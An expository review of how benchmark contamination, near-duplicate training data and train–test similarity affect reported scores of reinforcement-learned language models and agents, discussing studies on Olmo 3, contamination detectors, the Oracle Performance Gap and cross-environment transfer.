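The clearest documented case is Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the model's RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the developers had reported scores. Among puzzles with grids of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The developers have since corrected the error.

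Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the RL stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. That is plausible but unproven. The score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no copies in that stage's data.

### Paraphrases and translations

Training on one problem can teach a model to solve a test problem that is worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. This includes rewordings of the same task and more general versions of it.

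They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data. The search had three steps:

1. An embedding model turned each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists.
2. For each test problem, the team ranked the training examples by similarity and kept candidates from the top 0.1%.
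3. A language model judged up to 100 candidates per problem from each dataset, and a stronger model checked the pairs it accepted.

The team compared the first judge with their own labels for 190 pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of equivalent pairs and at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other, so it probably undercounted.

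Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. So did 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. The team found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

The MBPP figure is less serious than it seems, because many of the duplicates are probably ordinary programming knowledge rather than leaked test material. One exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of code will contain one. The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, Olmo 3's 2 million fine-tuning examples would include about 800 duplicates of each exercise.

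Standard filters rarely catch such duplicates. The most common kind is n-gram overlap, which removes a training text if it shares a long enough run of words or characters with a test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
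| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, leaving mainly duplicates that such filters miss. N-gram filters would remove more from raw web text, but they would still miss most rewritten problems, and a translated problem shares almost no word sequences with the original.

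Embeddings can find rewritten problems and, if the embedding model handles several languages, translated ones too, but choosing a similarity cut-off is difficult. Above 0.8, 60–85% of the pairs the team sampled were duplicates, but many duplicates scored lower. A cut-off low enough to catch those also removes a lot of useful training data that merely covers the same topic.

### What near-duplicates do to a score

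To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half. They then tested the model on the original problems of both halves:

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen / unseen half | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen half | MBPP, seen / unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 66.0 | – / 36.9 | – / 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
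| Rewritten duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – / 68.6 | – / 22.9 | – / 48.8 |

The model gained about 20 points on MuSR problems it had not practised, but its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%. The team calls this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on the rest of a benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

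TrueDetective is weak evidence for the second part of that claim, though. Guessing scores about 24% on this test, so it may be too hard to show any improvement. The solutions used for fine-tuning also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the fine-tuned model may have learned a better way to work through murder mysteries. The other benchmarks give less support. Fine-tuning on paraphrased puzzles barely changed the ZebraLogic score. Fine-tuning on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

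In another experiment, the team fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half of the problems than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, the advantage appeared late, partly because the clean model got worse. The team describes this amount of duplication as realistic, but they based it on MBPP and found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems in the data they searched. The result shows that a small share of duplicates can raise a score, but not that duplicates have raised published MuSR scores.

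### Using the test without its answers

A developer can also train on test questions without knowing the answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model attempts each test question many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Shao and colleagues' results with majority-vote rewards on ordinary training problems suggest that this may work almost as well as training with true answers. Keeping the answers secret therefore doesn't keep a prompt held out. If the developer discloses the method, the score is a fair measure of how well the model adapts to a known set of questions, but the developer needs other questions to measure what it learned in general.

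Choosing a checkpoint or a temperature by its test score has a smaller effect and involves no training on the test. Suppose a developer has ten equally good checkpoints and runs each once on AIME'24. The best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 7 points with the run-to-run variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for R1-Distill-1.5B. Averaging ten attempts per problem reduces the excess to about 2 points. Searching the training data cannot reveal this selection, so readers depend on developers to say how they chose.

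### Canary strings, dates, new problems and private tests

As a safeguard, benchmark authors can put a unique code, called a **canary string**, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then discard any document that contains the code, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. Filtering works only if developers look for the code, and it misses copies that lack it, such as a problem that someone retypes in a forum. Parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data even though the benchmark had a canary string.

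**Date cut-offs** restrict the test to problems published after the developers collected their training data. This rules out direct copying if the date is right, but the known date often covers only pretraining, and the developers may have gathered fine-tuning and RL data months later. New contest problems can also resemble old ones. Scores can drop on a newer test simply because it is harder, as with AIME'25.

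**Freshly generated problems** avoid the question of dates. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that authors keep refreshing or that draw at random from a growing pool. But a program built around a language model writes the MuSR mysteries, and in their tests, training on some of them helped just as much with the others. New problems from a familiar generator can therefore rule out recall of specific answers but not practice on the format.

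**Private test sets** keep the questions off the web, but outsiders then can't check them for errors or for overlap with public problems. The questions also stop being private if the evaluators send them to a company that keeps its customers' inputs.

### How many copies it takes

Finding a test problem in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured this by pretraining small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with solutions, to ordinary web text.

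With ten or fewer copies of the test set in the training text, scores under greedy decoding stayed near those of uncontaminated models. With around 100 copies, they jumped close to the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text.

Even a single copy made the models noticeably better at predicting the text of the test solutions. The team estimated that uncontaminated training could not reach the same level with any amount of computing power. That estimate extrapolates from five small models, so the exact comparison is uncertain. But the result shows that a likelihood test can detect contamination too slight to affect the score.

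The models had learned only the exact text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as without contamination. This seems to conflict with the MuSR results, but Schaeffer and colleagues' models were far too small to solve competition problems by reasoning. Olmo 3 and the Qwen models had useful skills before fine-tuning, so they could learn something more general from a duplicate.

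Further training on new web text reduced the effect of the contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies and worsened them in models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models got better at new problems but lost some of what they had memorised.

### Whether temperature removes the benefit

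Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the temperature, without top-p or any other cut-off. Scores were stable up to a temperature of 0.56 and then fell quickly. In models trained with 1,000 copies, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. With ten copies or fewer, the same change cut the score by a factor of about 2.

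The reason is that a memorised solution has to survive at every token. Suppose the model gives each memorised token a probability of 99% and a single wrong alternative 1%, and that it can't recover from a mistake:

| Temperature | Chance of completing 100 tokens | Chance of completing 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 96% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |

The experiments showed the same dependence on length. In the largest model, trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

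Real models also become more certain as they get further into a memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average negative log-probability of token t as

L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

E is the part of the uncertainty that never fades, and α measures how quickly the rest does. The chance of reproducing a whole solution is roughly exp(−Σ L_t), summed over its tokens. If E is clearly above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, so the model can reproduce even very long solutions. Sampling at temperature τ changes α to about α/τ, so a model can reproduce a memorised solution at a low temperature even if it would fail to at temperature 1.

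Using temperature 1 as a remedy for contamination would be a mistake. Many reasoning tests use 0.6, just above the range in which the benefit from contamination was stable. Top-p can also restore that benefit at temperature 1. In the example above, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the wrong alternative at every step. Larger models can often recover from a wrong token by reasoning, or may have memorised only a short final answer. In the Fudan team's tests, sampling at 0.7 had only a small effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score.

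Reinforcement learning might produce a false gain in the same way. If training makes likely tokens even more likely, a model that used to deviate from a memorised solution at temperature 1 may start to reproduce it in full. Its score would then rise even if the decoding settings stayed the same, so matching them can't by itself rule out this kind of gain. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test models after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether this happens.

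### Detecting contamination after reinforcement learning

When the training data is secret, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether a problem was in it. Researchers usually measure detectors built for this purpose by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problem from the training data above a randomly chosen problem that was not in it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

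Most older detectors look for text that the model predicts unusually well. This works for pretraining and fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce a given text, but less well for RLVR, where the model writes its own solutions and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. The partial-prompt test that exposed Qwen's memory of MATH-500 has the same weakness, because RLVR doesn't train a model to write the question.

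In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 64 MATH-500 problems among 640 GRPO training prompts for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. A detector based on the likelihood of the reference solutions had an AUC of 0.49 both before and after 20 steps of GRPO. After two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions, its AUC was 0.91.

Accuracy did change. After RL, the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the seen problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones. The resulting gap of 8.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9, and more than half of the increase in the gap came from the drop on unseen problems. These results are modest evidence that contamination during RL can affect scores without leaving a trace in likelihoods. Wang and colleagues saw no clear benefit from adding test questions to a short RL run, so the effect may depend on the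 model and the amount of training.

Reinforcement learning also makes earlier contamination harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on contaminated data, then trained them with RL on clean problems. The average AUC of LiRA, a detector that compares the model with a reference model, fell from 0.89 before RL to 0.80 after it. A simpler likelihood detector fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The contaminated model still scored higher after RL, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same RL training. When the team instead fine-tuned reasoning models on test questions as the last training step, most detectors performed close to chance.

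Newer detectors look for signs of RL itself, which tends to make a model's solutions to practised problems more alike. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Self-Critique. It asks the model to solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two attempts. If the patterns are very similar, the model has probably practised the problem. Its average AUC was 0.70 for a Qwen model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek model, while most older detectors scored around 0.5.

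Each AIME exam provided only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, so an AUC of 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.18. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Critique on eight other models and found an average AUC of 0.51.

Their own method samples 32 solutions to a problem and counts the edits needed to turn each into its nearest neighbour. The score is the average of the ten smallest counts, and a low score suggests that the model was trained on the problem. The method averaged 0.70 over the eight models and worked almost as well when the team paraphrased the problems. On another model, it reached 0.80 for maths and 0.69 for code.

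For four of the eight models, the seen problems came from the training data and the unseen ones from other collections, such as AIME. The detector could therefore have been responding to difficulty or style, since harder problems may lead to more varied solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained the other four models themselves and used logic puzzles of the same kind for both groups. The average for those four was 0.68, so difficulty and style don't explain most of the result.

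The detector in *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's internal signals change when a problem is paraphrased or its key information is blanked out. It needs access to the weights and a set of problems known to be clean. At best, it had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of seen problems while wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. But the test used only 30 seen and 30 unseen problems, and here too the two sets came from different sources.

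Even in that best case, the detector is too weak to identify individual problems reliably. If a model had trained on 50 of a benchmark's 500 problems, the detector would correctly flag about 23 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 450. It would be more useful for comparing a whole benchmark with a clean set of similar problems, since small differences add up over hundreds of questions. However, it is difficult to find a set that is equally hard and certain to be clean.

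## How different the test tasks must be from the training tasks

Even if a developer removes every copy and paraphrase of the test problems from the training data, the test score may still be weak evidence of general ability. This happens when the training problems are so similar to the test problems that practising on them prepares a model just as well as practising on the test itself.

### Training on the test set on purpose

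Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, looked for this problem by contaminating models deliberately. They took benchmarks with an official training set and test set, trained one copy of a model on each set, and scored both copies on the test set. They call the copy that practised the test problems the oracle. The **Oracle Performance Gap** (OPG) is its relative lead:

OPG = (oracle's test score − ordinary model's test score) / oracle's test score

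Both copies answer the same problems, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't distort the result, as it can when researchers compare one model's training and test scores.

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.04% after GRPO on the training set and 74.00% after GRPO on the test set. The OPG is (74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00, or −0.05%, so practising the actual test problems brought no advantage. The other benchmarks gave similar results:

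| Benchmark | Untrained | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition maths) | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

Each trained score is an average of ten runs, and all four differences are smaller than the scores' margins of error. The gap also stayed below 2% for a smaller Qwen model, for a Llama model, and at other sampling temperatures.

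Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger gaps. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.00% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training set and 64.20% after fine-tuning on the test set, an OPG of 34.6%. Chen and colleagues present this as the normal gap, which no longer appears under reinforcement learning. However, the untrained model scored 68.80%, so even fine-tuning on the test set made it worse. Every model fine-tuned on a training set did worse than its untrained version. Much of the 34.6% may therefore reflect a difference in how badly the two fine-tuning runs damaged the model, and it is not a good estimate of the gap that supervised training normally produces.

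### What a gap near zero means

Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test problems unseen is no longer enough to measure generalisation. But models that generalised completely to the test problems would also show a gap of zero. In CoinRun, the difference in performance between old and new levels disappeared once agents had trained on enough levels, a sign that they had learned the game. Likewise, the models here may have learned whatever MATH's training problems can teach about its test problems.

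On the same MATH test, the trained 7-billion-parameter model still scores 5 points above its baseline and 9 points above the trained 3-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show that the models failed to learn or that the benchmark is useless. But the test can't distinguish a model that is good only at MATH problems from one with broader mathematical skill.

The oracle is also weaker than its name suggests, because it still failed 26% of the problems it was trained on. It attempted each problem only 25 times during training, five times in each of five passes. It received feedback on whether its answers were right but was given no solutions, and it learned nothing from a problem when all five attempts failed. The overtraining experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggests that more training would probably open a gap.

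A model trained repeatedly on a small set of tasks can learn to solve them almost every time. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 160 software bugs that it had already fixed at least once in four attempts. They did this to test whether their training system worked at all, since a system that can't learn 160 solvable tasks is unlikely to do well on thousands. Two public training recipes reached success rates of about 70% and then became unstable. After the team corrected how it awarded rewards and how it kept the learner and the sampler consistent, the model averaged 95.8% between passes 200 and 230 through the bugs. By then it had tried each bug more than 1,000 times, at five attempts per pass.

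The test detects training recipes that teach a model tasks it later forgets. Suppose that in each pass a model masters a fraction g of the tasks it can't yet do and forgets a fraction d of those it can. The share it has mastered levels off at g / (g + d), where gains and losses balance. If g is 10% and d is 1%, that share is about 91%, however long training continues. Early progress depends mostly on g, so a short run can look good even when forgetting will keep the final share low.

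Reinforcement learning can therefore master particular tasks, and a small OPG after 25 attempts per problem doesn't rule out memorisation after 1,000 attempts. The two experiments differ in model, subject and choice of tasks, so they don't show when a gap would appear. The training success rate can't show whether the coding model memorised 160 fixes or became better at fixing bugs of that kind.

The gap may also be small because training mainly brought out abilities the models already had, in which case the choice of training problems would matter little. The larger model made nearly its full gain, reaching 73.64%, with only a tenth of the MATH training set. This agrees with the earlier results from training on a single algebra problem. The GSM8K result fits this explanation less well, since a tenth of its training set added only 0.4 of the eventual 3.3 points.

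Contamination could also hide a gap, because a model that memorised the test problems before reinforcement learning has little to gain from training on them again. Chen and colleagues dismiss this because both trained copies beat the untrained model. This argument is weak, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500 and its score there still improved with almost any reward. The small gaps for Llama, and on subjects other than maths, are better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

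### Harder, more distant and altered problems

Chen and colleagues then ran three tests that might reveal what the ordinary split had missed. In the first, they used a language model to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The five larger models had similar averages across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On Level 5 problems, however, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the other four averaged 54.9%.

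These scores come from the training problems, so the 9-point lead could be due to memorisation or to skill at hard problems. Results on new problems don't show which. After training on Level 5, the larger model gained 12 points on the problems it had practised and 2.5 on new ones of the same level. The smaller model gained 3 points on practised problems and 25 on new ones. The scores on new problems differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has only 40 problems per level, and the team chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the same test.

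The team also argues that skill transfers from hard problems to easy ones but not the reverse. It cites the larger model, which scored 94.5% on Level 1 after training on Level 5, but only 52.0% on Level 5 after training on Level 1. However, the untrained model scored 95.5% on the same Level 1 problems and 52.0% on the same Level 5 problems, so almost all of the gap comes from the difficulty of the problems. The smaller models provide better support for the argument. On the balanced test, they averaged 78.5% after training on Level 5 and 72.0% after training on Level 1, from a baseline of 69.0%.

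The distribution test measured similarity in meaning. The team compared nearly 45,000 problems with an embedding model. They trained on a tight cluster of 2,000 problems and tested on five groups of 80, each further from the cluster:

| Change from the untrained model (points) | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
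| 7-billion-parameter model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Both models gained less as the problems became less familiar. This steady decline is stronger evidence than the losses on the least familiar problems, where 2.5 points amount to two problems out of 80. Training on a narrow set helped mostly with similar problems, and it isn't clear that it harmed the models on others. The decline may be less steep in practice, since developers usually train on more varied problems.

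For the counterfactual test, a language model rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule for the solver to follow. One problem replaced the product in the formula for counting a number's divisors with a sum. For 12, which is 2² × 3, the false rule gives (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5, but the trained model used the usual formula and answered 6. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

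The drop shows that the trained models often ignored an unfamiliar rule, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused this. The team didn't test the untrained models, which may have done just as badly or worse. Wu and colleagues' results with newly invented symbols suggest that training with true rewards can make a model better at following new rules.

### Levels of novelty for agents

For agents, more can change between training and test than the wording of a problem. The tasks may share a program that generates them, a set of tools, or the way the environment reports what happened. It helps to separate four levels:

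| What is new in the test | Example | What a drop can reveal | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The same game with different random events | A memorised sequence of moves | A memorised task |
| Task | Another order from the same shop | Memorised answers | Habits that work only in this environment |
| Repository, scene or subject | Bugs in other software, or another house | Reliance on familiar code, layouts or facts | Reliance on familiar tools and feedback |
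| Environment and interface | A household instead of a shop, with other commands | Reliance on the tools, hints and formats of training | Which of the many changes caused the drop |

The levels don't form a strict scale of difficulty, because a new task in a familiar repository can be harder than a simple one in an unfamiliar repository. At every level, the useful figure is therefore the change in score from the untrained model on the same tasks.

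Researchers use different names for these levels. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls a test in-domain if the training and validation tasks are separate sets from one environment, and cross-domain if training and test share no environment. It describes moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain. By contrast, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies "out-of-distribution" to new rooms in the same simulated household.

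### Following a run with held-out tasks

New tasks from a source used in training are a weak test of broad ability but a good way to monitor a training run. Because they resemble the training tasks, a drop in performance on them is easier to interpret than a drop in an unfamiliar environment.

The training reward alone is not enough to track a model's performance. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 7,500 software bugs and tracked its progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs whose fixes are checked automatically by running tests. The success rate peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps, while their adjusted training reward fell by only 3.4% in relative terms.

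The reward did not show the decline because, to save computing time, the team removed each bug from training once the model had fixed it in all eight attempts of a group, and counted it as solved from then on. By step 450, they had removed 48% of the bugs. When the team retested a sample of these, the average success rate was about 95% at step 350 and 85% at step 500, so the model was forgetting how to fix bugs it no longer trained on. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same bugs stayed at about 97%.

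Almost all the bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from other repositories. But the retested bugs came from all three sources of training data, and the success rate fell by 10 to 12 points on bugs from each. New tasks from those sources would probably have revealed the problem too.

Held-out tasks can also show that the recipe with better training results is worse. The team trained two models on the same 4,889 bugs, one with the original tests, which accepted some wrong fixes, and the other with stricter tests. By step 250, the model with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its training bugs, compared with 29.0% for the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the model with stricter tests scored 59.1% at step 200, while the other scored no higher than 55.5% through step 350. Most of the team's comparisons use a single run per recipe, but the model with stricter tests led at every step where they compared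 the two.

### Checking for shared repositories

A test on new repositories is informative only if the repositories really are new. Developers often look for overlap by comparing task IDs. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this for their three sets of training tasks and found no matches with SWE-bench Verified, but they consider this weak evidence because each source of tasks has its own naming system:

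| Source | Example of a task ID |
|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (training) | `pillow@5908ccc5` |
| Scale-SWE (training) | `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103` |
| SWE-bench Verified (test) | `pallets__flask-5014` |

The same bug would have a different name in each source, so a search for identical names would find nothing even if the tasks overlapped completely. The team says this is true of all three training sources, but that seems too strong for SWE-rebench, which includes names such as `audreyr__cookiecutter-964` that follow the benchmark's pattern. For the other two, the absence of matches doesn't show that the tasks are different.

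The team therefore compared repositories as well. Only one of SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories, the web framework Flask, appeared in the training data. The main training set of 7,500 tasks and a comparison set of the same size each contained one Flask task, and neither was the benchmark's single Flask task. None of the 4,889 bugs used to compare the original and stricter tests came from the 12 repositories.

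This is a much better check, since it also covers different bugs in the same software. One shared repository with one task on each side could hardly affect a score based on 483 problems. But the check can't show what Qwen3.5 had learned before reinforcement learning. The 12 repositories are public, so their code and bug fixes may have been in its pretraining text. That could have raised both the baseline and the final score, which is another reason to look at the gain. The team reports this screening only for SWE-bench Verified, not for SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark it used as its final test.

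With this training data, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes several programming languages, while all the training tasks were in Python. On the second version of SWE-bench Pro, the model gained 21.5 points on the Python tasks and 21.8 overall. These figures imply that its score on the other languages rose from about 34% to 56%. The team picked the best sampling settings for each checkpoint, which may affect the exact gains but is unlikely to explain increases of this size. The agent used the same two tools throughout, one to run commands and one to edit files, so these results show transfer to new code and new languages with familiar tools.

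### New rooms in the same household

ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household in which an agent finds, cleans, heats or moves objects with short commands. It has a set of scenes reserved for testing, so researchers can test an agent in new rooms with the same commands and types of task as in training.

Dupty and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter agents. They had trained one with an existing method, GiGPO, and the other with a small penalty each time it received an observation it had already seen in that attempt. Each agent played 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones:

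| Agent | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Penalty for repeated observations | 95.3% | 94.5% |

The GiGPO agent succeeded in eight fewer episodes in the new scenes, and Dupty and colleagues' agent in one fewer. They conclude that their agent generalises markedly better. Their agent was clearly better than the GiGPO agent in the new scenes, with 15 more successes in the same games. But the conclusion about generalisation depends on the difference between the two drops, which could easily be chance, especially with only one checkpoint per method.

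A second comparison, with and without the penalty after 100 training steps, supports the same conclusion. Without the penalty, the agent found the object it needed in 76.6% of episodes in familiar scenes and 64.8% in new ones. With it, the agent succeeded in 87.5% and 85.9%. A plausible reason is that an agent that avoids returning to places it has searched doesn't need to know the layout. For both fully trained agents, most of what they had learned still worked in new rooms.

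### New environments and commands

Xi and colleagues' agents mostly improved little outside the environment they were trained in. Training in ALFWorld raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate there from 13.2% to 91.8%, but raised its score in the other four environments by an average of 4.9 points. Those four were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

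The averages conceal large differences. For the 7-billion-parameter agents, the changes in points from the untrained model were:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
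| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Five of the 20 changes outside the training environment were negative, and for the smaller agents seven of 20 were negative. Changes of a point or two mean little because each environment has only 90 to 400 test tasks, but some of the others are too large to dismiss.

The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, is plausibly due to better searching, which both environments require. The untrained agent often pasted its whole instruction into the shop's search box, but after training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details instead. It gained slightly more in WebShop than in SearchQA itself.

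Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's interface caused the largest loss, which occurred when an agent trained on BabyAI was tested on WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on the list and planned less for itself. But the 3-billion-parameter agent, trained in the same way, improved on WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%. Dependence on the list can't be the full explanation unless it affects only the larger model.

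Transfer also depends on the target environment. Nearly every agent improved in TextCraft and BabyAI, while few improved much in ALFWorld or SearchQA. ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent gets no hint about how to correct its commands. Testing only in BabyAI would therefore have made transfer look much better than testing only in ALFWorld.

Xi and colleagues got better results by training in more environments. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3% on WebShop and 82.5% on TextCraft, about as well as agents trained in only one of them. The order of training could affect scores in environments the agent hadn't trained in. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% on TextCraft, but one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%, below the untrained model's 33.6%. Adding an environment to training can thus fix poor performance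 in that environment, but developers then need a different one for the test.

### When training in one environment erases another

Liu, Guan and colleagues found less transfer and more loss than Xi and colleagues did. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its performance there could hardly fall. The team therefore prepared two starting models, one trained briefly in WebShop with reinforcement learning and the other fine-tuned on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld.

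From the fine-tuned starting model, training in any one environment lowered the score in all three others:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

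These scores are averages over four late checkpoints and three runs, so a single bad checkpoint can't explain all twelve declines. The result doesn't directly contradict the mostly positive transfers between Xi and colleagues' environments, because most of the test environments here were not new to the model. A lower WebShop score after training in Sokoban shows that the model forgot some of what it had learned about WebShop. With the other starting model, which had just trained in WebShop, training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%.

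Sokoban was the only environment in which neither starting model had been trained. There, the fine-tuned model lost 2 to 5 points, while the other gained 1.5 points after training in ALFWorld and 0.3 after training in WebShop. Fine-tuning seems to have protected skills in the environments it covered but reduced performance in the one it didn't. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one environment and the two starting models differ in other ways.

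Liu, Guan and colleagues also found that training on SciWorld and Sokoban did the least harm to other skills. Both environments give the agent a lot of text to read at each step and require long plans, whereas ALFWorld, which did the most harm, has the shortest descriptions. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other skills better than ALFWorld's realistic household did. Four environments are too few to establish that the amount of text and the length of plans explain the difference, so the team tested the first by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts.

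The extra text usually helped. When the fine-tuned model trained in WebShop with it, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%. Its Sokoban and SciWorld scores were also somewhat higher, but still below those of the starting model. With the other starting model, the extra text lowered both Sokoban scores by about 2 points. The experiment supports the idea that agents learn to rely too much on tidy observations, though it doesn't test the effect of longer plans.

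### Corecraft and outside benchmarks

The agents in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, report results for GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion. Their company, Surge AI, built Corecraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The agent works in customer support and has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders, checking whether parts are compatible and processing returns.

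Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judged whether the agent's final response met them. The training reward was the share of criteria met, but in the test an agent passed a task only if it met all of them. The team randomly assigned 1,000 tasks to training and 150 to testing. After one pass of GRPO, the pass rate on the test tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

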